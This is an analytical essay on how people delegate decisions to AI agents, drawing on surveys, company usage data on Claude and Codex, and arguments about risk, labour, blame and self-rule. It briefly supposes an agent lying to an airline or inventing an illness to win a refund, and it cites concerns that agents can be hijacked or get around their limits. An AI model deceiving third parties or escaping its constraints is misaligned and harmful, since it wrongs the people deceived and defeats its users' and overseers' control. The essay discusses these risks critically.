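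A person can serve many of these purposes without overruling the machine on the question it answers better. A doctor can leave a machine's diagnosis unchanged and still help the patient understand it and decide what to do. The traveler can decide to visit her sister and leave the agent to judge whether the connection is long enough.

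## What people hand over to AI agents and what they keep

In most experiments on joint decisions, researchers fix how people and AI divide the work, but outside the laboratory people choose what to hand over. Surveys have measured how people would like to divide the work, and AI companies have begun to publish data on how their users divide it.

### What people say they want

In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), Lubars and Tan asked people how they would want to divide 100 tasks with AI. The answers ranged from no AI to AI alone, with two kinds of shared work in between. Few people wanted AI to have full control, and they strongly preferred to lead with the machine helping. Trust in the AI predicted these preferences better than how risky or difficult the task was, or how much people wanted to do it themselves. But hardly anyone had used a capable AI agent in 2019, so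 people were mostly judging hypothetical systems.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about tasks from their own jobs, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations. It introduced the Human Agency Scale, on which a higher grade means more human involvement.

| Grade | How the work gets done | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does the task alone | The agent books the whole trip |
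| H2 | The AI needs a little human input at key points | It asks the traveler for her dates and budget, then books |
| H3 | The person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | They compare flights and hotels together |
| H4 | The AI needs substantial human input to succeed | She plans the trip, and it looks up fares when she asks |
| H5 | The AI can't work without continuous human involvement | She guides it through every search |

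Workers favored automating about 46 percent of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. Shao and colleagues also had AI experts grade how much human involvement each task required, and workers wanted more than the experts thought necessary on nearly half the tasks.

The wording may have made equal partnership (H3) more popular, because H3 is described as the human and the AI doing better together than either would alone. That is an appealing option, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that on average such pairs don't outperform both the human alone and the AI alone.

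Some people want both to work with AI and to hand work over to it. In a survey that began in April 2026, Anthropic asked users of its Claude models what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. More than half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs.

### Sorting conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports with data on how people use Claude. A model classifies each conversation in a sample as one of five types, which Anthropic (2026) groups into automation and augmentation.

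| Type | What the user does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little further discussion | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then responds to the result | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on her own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

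Anthropic describes the two categories as delegating to Claude and collaborating with it. According to Anthropic's January 2026 edition, each category's share on Claude.ai, the company's website for the public, has risen and fallen over time.

| Month | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

The augmentation share reached 53 percent in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The share had shifted partly because directive conversations rose from 27 to 39 percent of the total by August 2025, then fell to 32 percent by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory across conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more. Companies that connect Claude to their own software use it mostly for automation.

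These shares cover only the website. Coding work has been moving from the website to more automated products, so people could be delegating more overall even while its shares stay level.

In February 2026, people who had held Claude accounts for at least six months were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude, and less likely to hand it over in a directive conversation. Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more. Experienced users' conversations also succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 to 4 points after adjusting for the kind of task and other differences. They may have learned to use Claude better, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it and so be missing from the experienced group.

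The categories don't quite match delegation and augmentation as defined here. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then tells it to make the email more casual. This conversation counts as automation, even though the user is still making choices during the work.

### Planning and execution

A single label for a whole conversation also hides which decisions the person kept. If a traveler tells an agent to book an aisle seat on Monday's 8 a.m. nonstop to Los Angeles and two nights at the hotel next to the office, the index would probably classify this as automation, although she made every choice she cares about. If another traveler spends an hour asking Claude where to go, where to stay and what to see, and accepts each suggestion, his conversation could count as augmentation, although Claude planned the trip.

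Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines decisions made in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each one by whether the user or Claude had made it. It also classified them as planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, or execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

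On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the person would make 7 of the first and 8 of the second, or 30 percent of the total. The combined figure would suggest that Claude was mostly in charge, even though the person made most of the decisions about what to do. But the count doesn't show how much each decision mattered. If one of the 3 planning decisions left to Claude was which approach to take, it could have affected the work more than the person's 7 planning decisions did.

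Claude did more work between prompts when it made more of the planning decisions. It took about 16 actions per prompt when it made over 80 percent of them, and about 8 when the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions.

Claude did more work per prompt for experts, taking about 12 actions and writing 3,200 words, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than of programming. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notices when the script mishandles the end of the month.

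Users can delegate more work per prompt without giving Claude more discretion. The accountant's precise instructions may keep Claude busy for longer than a novice's vague request would, but leave it fewer choices. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, her delegation may be more closed.

More expert users also got better results. Novices' sessions succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, but a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons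 could have made its user look like a novice.

Scientists also seem to use Claude most for the middle of a project. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 34 percent of Claude sessions and 48 percent of Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 28 percent of researchers' working time. The scientists surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than analysis. They may be keeping the work they value most for themselves, or Claude may be more useful for analysis.

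For travel, the split may be reversed. Anthropic estimated what would remain of various jobs without the tasks people already bring to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine work such as buying tickets and collecting payments. The data came from November 2025, when most people used Claude through a chat window, which is better suited to planning a trip than to paying for it. What people keep may therefore depend on what the product can do as well as on what they want to decide themselves.

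### The effect of the product

The June 2026 edition of the index has more direct evidence about products. Anthropic had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (an extreme amount). Translations scored low because the original text largely determines the result, while websites scored high because building one involves many choices.

People delegated much more in Claude Code than in the chat window or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. Across all kinds of work, Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when they did the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in what they were making.

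Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model in explaining this gap. Claude Code sessions used Anthropic's strongest models more often, but Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model.

That is plausible, but people also choose which product to use. Someone who wants to work out her views as she writes may open a chat, while someone who has already written detailed notes may give them to Claude Code and ask for a finished post. A single prompt can also contain many decisions. To measure the effect of the product itself, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chat or Claude Code and give them the same writing task.

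### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does after one prompt.)

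Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before Claude takes it, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits the finding that experienced users of the website collaborate more, because someone can discuss a plan with Claude over several rounds and still not want to approve each command.

The figures don't prove that experienced users are watching closely. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one, but once she turns approvals off, she has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so some of the rise in interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The rates are averages for groups, so the people who approve automatically aren't necessarily the ones who interrupt. Approval fatigue could also explain part of the move away from manual approval.

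The reasons for interrupting suggest that people do follow some of the work. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 percent because the user had changed the requirements.

Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), which returns a planning decision to the user. Only 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

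The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so many users were probably still at the keyboard when Claude finished. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. These figures predate auto mode, so newer users may no longer start by approving each step.

### Bigger tasks and several agents

OpenAI's data suggest that people now hand over much larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, the company's agent for programming and other work. A model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The table shows the share of active personal-account users who made at least one request of a given size during the month.

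| Largest request | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour or more of human work | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These figures could rise even if the typical request stayed the same size, because someone who makes more requests has more chances to make a big one. If 1 percent of requests are for eight hours of work, someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one such request, and someone who makes 30 has a 26 percent chance. Growing use could explain some of the increase, though probably not all of it.

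People usually made their biggest request first. The opening request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Johnston and colleagues suggest that users hand over a broad task and then refine it with narrower requests. Under the index's categories, such a conversation could easily count as automation even if the user made important choices in the later requests.

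Running several agents at once was still unusual outside OpenAI. In one week in June 2026, about two-thirds of Codex users with personal or company accounts never had two running at the same time. Among OpenAI staff, 11 percent never did, and 29 percent had five or more running at once at some point. The median employee's agents worked a total of 2.5 hours on June 11. At the 99th percentile, the total that day was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

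The difference between OpenAI and its customers can't be due to the model alone, since many customers had access to similar models. OpenAI's staff had unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who could show them what worked, support that a traveler booking flights by herself doesn't have. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI-generated text rose from about 20 to 75 percent within a month in spring 2026. Better tools may have contributed, but the company was also pressing its staff to use Codex throughout their work.

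### Inside an AI company

Staff at the AI company Anthropic delegate heavily to AI agents. By August 2026, agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). An employee who only supervised would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Even nontechnical staff would need half the work week to read everything their agents produced.

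Employees took on what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work," such as building tools that show what their agents are doing. Hiring managers also began to put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical knowledge and implementation. That fits the split in Claude Code, where people keep most of the planning and hand over most of the execution. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

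AI companies are poor guides to most other workplaces. Anthropic has acknowledged that its engineers are privileged, with early access to new tools and relatively stable jobs. These engineers also know a lot about how AI models fail, which should make them better than most people at deciding what to hand over.

### What the data leave out

Nearly all of these usage figures come from companies that sell the products. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that people remain in charge. Outside researchers can't easily check either claim because the conversations are private.

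Privacy is also why the companies use AI models to classify the conversations. Some of the labels are mostly accurate. When a model labeled a Claude Code session as having created or changed code, the label matched automatic records more than 90 percent of the time. But there are no such records of who made a decision. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude often labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the study's estimate that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of agents' actions is probably too high.

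A transcript also leaves out much of what people do. The traveler may discuss her trip with a colleague before writing to the agent, which would make her look less involved in the planning than she was. She may also read the agent's itinerary and then book something else, which would make the agent look more successful than it was.

The June study of Claude Code covers only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says the use that the study left out, such as agents that other software starts automatically, is a substantial share of the total. People presumably make fewer decisions while those agents run, so the 70 and 20 percent figures can't describe delegation in general.

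The users are also unusual. Anthropic's survey findings cover about 9,700 regular Claude users who chose to answer, and only 12 percent of them were women. Respondents who automated more of their work were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, but this may be because enthusiasts delegate more. Respondents who automated more were about as likely as others to say that they learned more with AI. Anthropic points out that people can lose skills while believing they are learning, which is consistent with the research on supervision.

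Programmers also have an advantage over most other users because they can often test code before accepting it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February data. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so people there may be slower to delegate the work, or may delegate it without being able to check it. The traveler is somewhere in between, because she can confirm a fare and an arrival time in a minute but won't know whether the hotel is noisy until she has slept there.

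## Arguments for keeping choices with people and for handing them over

Data on how much people delegate to AI can't establish how much they should delegate. Some writers want people to keep more choices because of what machines might do. Others worry about how delegating affects workers, the people who get blamed for accidents, or a person's own judgment. There are also good arguments for handing choices over, especially when human mistakes harm someone other than the person choosing.

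### Risk and control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue roughly as follows:

1. AI agents make mistakes, and attackers can hijack them.
2. The more control people give an agent, the more harm it can do before anyone stops it.
3. A fully autonomous agent has no clear benefit over one that leaves people some control.
4. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

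They collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, then considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy and safety. They listed what could go wrong but did not estimate how often it would.

Their list also includes benefits that grow with autonomy, such as efficiency and more help for users, which makes the premise about benefits the easiest to dispute. If letting an agent pay without asking costs the traveler an average of $5 per trip in bad purchases but saves her time worth $20, she should accept the added risk.

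Mitchell and colleagues could reply that they allow agents that work within limits, as this one does. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints," and an agent with that ability might get around the spending limit that keeps her average loss at $5. In other settings, such limits protect people's lives.

But their own scale counts any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include an ordinary programming agent confined to one folder. The argument is much stronger against agents that can escape their limits than against agents that write code.

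Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. That is a good reason to require a human check before an irreversible act, but one case can't show that people usually improve a machine's decisions.

### Workers and bargaining power

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson, an economist, makes an argument about who holds power in an economy:

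1. Machines that copy what people already do can replace workers, while machines that help people do new things make workers more valuable.
2. Workers whom a business can replace lose bargaining power, both over pay and in politics.
3. People without bargaining power can't protect their share of the wealth that machines create.
4. Society should therefore stop favoring automation over augmentation.

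In the trap, people without power have no way to improve their position. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely, but the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the technology. He compares this to free trade, where economists proposed compensating the people it hurt, but the winners gained power and did not follow through.

He also thinks augmentation creates more value. In his example, if every job in ancient Greece had been automated, the Greeks would have had leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine. He wants to remove incentives to automate, not slow technology down. One such incentive is the US tax code, which in 2021 taxed top earners' wages at 37 percent and their long-term capital gains at 20 percent.

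In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) dispute the premise that automation and augmentation have opposite effects on workers. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, and their wages fell. It also augmented the skills of other drivers, so almost anyone with a car could do similar work for companies such as Uber.

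Their model has a job with two tasks, one that only specialists do well and one that anyone can do. Suppose a specialist who does both produces $100 of output in two hours, and anyone can earn $60 in that time elsewhere. AI then takes over the specialist's task. Any worker can now do the other task and produce $90, after paying for the AI and the extra coordination. If there are two other workers for every specialist, the most they can earn is:

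| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | $100 | $90 |
| Each of the other two | $60 | $90 |
| All three together | $220 | $270 |

The specialist may lose, but workers as a group gain and their pay becomes more equal. If every worker were a specialist, nobody would gain, and the threat of AI could push down pay even if no business adopted it.

The result depends on AI leaving the other task to people, as navigation software left the driving to a driver. Once AI does both tasks, as in a self-driving car, workers lose their bargaining power, which is the case that worries Brynjolfsson most.

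Recent evidence fits part of his argument. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and found no widespread job losses from AI. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers.

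These figures don't show that AI caused the gap, which shrinks after adjusting for education. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising before ChatGPT existed. The gap also came mostly from reduced hiring, with little change in base pay. So the data give some support to the premise that automation replaces workers, but much less to the claims about bargaining power and politics.

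### Blame for delegated acts

People who supervise machines may also take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a car, the crumple zone protects the driver. In her analogy, the blamed operator protects the reputation of the machine. Her argument has three premises:

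1. In a highly automated system, the operator has limited control over what happens.
2. After an accident, the public and the press tend to blame the operator anyway.
3. Responsibility should match control.

Anyone who has to answer for a machine's actions should therefore have real control over them, or carry less of the blame.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of an important water level, so the operators had inferred it from a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

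In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognize her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

A critic could say that these operators had more control than Elish allows. The Uber driver was looking down before the crash and may have been watching a video. Air France Flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Its pilots had enough height at first to recover by lowering the nose, but they pulled it up.

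Elish accepts that operators make mistakes but argues that other people had control too. Airbus knew that ice could block this type of speed sensor and had begun replacing it, but hadn't yet done so on this plane. The plane's stall warning also stopped when the nose was extremely high and started again when a pilot lowered it, so the right action set off an alarm. Research on supervision has long shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine, so a job that depends on this makes failure likely.

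Her cases can't show how often operators get too much blame. She cites a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard about it.

The law sometimes separates responsibility from control on purpose. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. This gives the pilot a strong reason to pay attention and makes it clear who must answer for a crash. This arrangement is harder to defend when the pilot couldn't have prevented the crash by paying attention.

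Matching responsibility to control also makes sense for AI agents. If the traveler tells her agent to get a refund by any means and it lies to the airline, she should share the blame, because she could easily have ruled out lying. If she asks for an ordinary refund and the agent invents an illness, most of the blame belongs to its developer. Her clicking "approve" should count against her only if the screen showed her the lie, since otherwise she would be a crumple zone, blamed for something she couldn't see.

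Delegation can also let people escape blame they deserve. In the experiments on dishonest delegation, people could profit from cheating without spelling out a lie. Always blaming the developer would encourage such cheating, but developers would have less reason to design carefully if the user always took the blame.

### Judgment needs practice

Philosophers also use "autonomy" for a person's ability to govern her own life, which is called self-rule here to keep it apart from the autonomy of machines. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* suggests this argument:

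1. Self-rule requires the ability to deliberate well, learn from experience and act on one's own judgment.
2. People develop and keep that ability by using it.
3. A machine that decides for someone takes away the practice, and one that offers ready-made answers reduces it.
4. People should therefore keep enough choices to stay good at choosing.

The premise about losing practice may be too strong, as the essay acknowledges. When machines take over decisions, some people start writing the rules, setting the limits and reviewing unusual cases, which also takes judgment. Pilots still know how to fly, and a traveler who writes her agent a list of priorities may think harder about what she wants than one who books the same flight every month.

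But someone who only writes rules may get little feedback on whether they are good ones. To find out, she would have to look at what the agent chose and what it passed over. Most people may just accept the settings a company chose, in which case the company gets the practice in writing rules.

This argument supports keeping some choices much more than others. Picking a seat teaches the traveler almost nothing about how to live. Deciding whether a cheaper fare is worth a Sunday evening away from home makes her weigh money against time with her family, and she can learn from the result.

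### Limited attention

People don't have time to make every choice themselves. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes a dilemma in which people who refuse AI's help may become overwhelmed and ineffective, especially when they compete with others who accept it, while those who rely on it may increasingly take their priorities from whoever designed the system.

The first half of the dilemma leads to an argument for delegating. A person has limited attention, and some choices matter much more to her than others. If an agent can handle the minor ones well enough, the attention she saves is worth more than what she loses by delegating, so she should hand them over and concentrate on the rest.

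This assumes that the traveler can tell in advance which choices are minor. She thought the day of her flight was settled until she saw the Sunday fare. If her agent decides what is important enough to show her, it has made one of the biggest choices. Koralus worries that AI could steer people on a huge scale by choosing which options to show them and how to present those options.

Making every choice herself wouldn't solve this, because the traveler can't study 400 flights carefully either. Koralus accepts that people have to leave some choices to defaults, but he wants AI to ask questions that help them examine their own views instead of steering them toward an answer. The traveler could answer "Does it have to be Monday?" in a few seconds, and the question might be more useful to her than a list of fares.

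How much to worry about steering depends partly on evidence of how well it works. Koralus notes that researchers have found it hard to produce large effects by rewording a choice, and that some of these effects fade with experience. After correcting for unpublished results, one analysis found no remaining evidence that such "nudges" work. But those studies mostly tested fixed wordings and defaults. An agent that knows a user well and talks to her every day could have more influence.

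### Choosing to delegate

Delegating can also be an exercise of self-rule, because governing one's own life includes choosing which decisions to make personally. Someone who freely hands over a decision, understands roughly what she is giving up and can take it back is still in charge of it. Stopping her in order to protect her self-rule would therefore override it.

The condition that the traveler can take the decision back is the hardest to meet. She may remain free to dismiss her agent at any time but become less able to do so in practice. After five years, she may no longer know how to plan a complicated trip without it, and if her competitors all use agents, she could also lose clients by going back to doing the work herself.

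People freely make choices that are hard to reverse, though, such as taking out a mortgage or moving abroad, and few would say that these violate their self-rule. Such choices do call for more care at the start, and perhaps some practice to keep the alternative open. This argument is weaker when an employer requires staff to use an agent, because the staff haven't freely chosen to delegate.

### When others bear the cost

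So far the traveler has mostly been risking her own money and time. Many decisions put other people at risk, which supports a stronger argument for handing them over:

1. For some tasks, machines cause less harm than people do.
2. The victims of a bad decision often had no say in who made it.
3. Wanting to decide for oneself doesn't justify causing extra harm to others.
4. People should therefore let machines do those tasks.

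Aviation supports the premise about harm. Elish, despite her criticisms, says that highly automated systems have made flying significantly safer overall. The usual future example is self-driving cars.

But a lower average can hide differences in who is harmed. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 100 people a year and self-driving cars would kill 60, including 20 who would have survived with human drivers. Switching to self-driving cars would save 60 people and kill 20 others, for a net gain of 40 lives. A machine's record may also come from easy conditions, or be too short to include a rare disaster. If every car runs the same software, one fault could affect them all at once.

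Supporters can answer that human drivers also fail in unusual conditions, and that people will die during the wait for perfect evidence. A city could begin with the roads and weather in which the cars have a good record, rather than handing over all driving at once. That answers much of the worry about evidence, but it doesn't settle whether saving 60 people justifies a change that kills 20 others. Most people would probably accept the change, since nobody can tell in advance who the 20 will be.

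The premise about extra harm is much harder to defend for public decisions. Citizens can reasonably claim a right to make the laws they live under, including some bad ones, even if a machine might write a better tax law than a parliament would.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly about this question in late 2026. Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 25, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It cited anonymous sources and didn't specify how many employees held this view.

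Mills also cited public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. But he also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

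Executives at Anthropic's rivals had argued for human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea," according to Castro (2026), in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

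Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought the report had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks letting AI complete whole tasks is clearly desirable in many cases, but he might slow or stop it if it threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without enough supervision.

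Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products," as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

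Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is useful, but many tasks fall between the two. Booking a trip is a task and writing a country's laws is governing, but deciding who receives a welfare payment is a task for the clerk and an act of government for the applicant. A better test might be whether a decision binds people who never agreed to let the machine make it, and whether they can get it overturned. By that test, having AI distribute an economy's resources is much closer to governing than to driving a car.

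Society could also lose control without handing over government. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that finance, politics and science will become too complicated for anyone to understand. People might then keep the formal right to decide but depend on machines to understand what they are deciding.

### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

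| Subject | Disagreement about facts | Disagreement about values |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous agents | Can people stop an agent before it does serious harm? | How much benefit would justify a small risk to life? |
| Replacing workers | Will businesses still need people for other tasks? | Is a good income enough without bargaining power? |
| Blame | Who could have prevented the accident? | Should one person answer for it regardless? |
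| Practice and attention | Which abilities fade, and how quickly? | Is choosing for oneself worthwhile when a machine would choose better? |
| Safer machines | How many people does each option harm? | May a change that saves more people put different people at risk? |
| Governing | Does automating many tasks lead to losing control of society? | Should people be free to govern themselves badly? |

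The argument for self-driving cars depends heavily on crash records, so an opponent could change her mind when the records improve. Wang's objection to handing society over to AI doesn't seem to depend on how well AI would govern, so evidence that it would govern well might not change his mind.

Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should stay in charge of society, so their stated values are closer than the headlines suggest. They may still disagree about which decisions people should keep and how much to give up in order to keep them. In the remarks that Mills and Castro quote, none of the three says how much worse than AI people would have to be at making a decision before he would hand it over.
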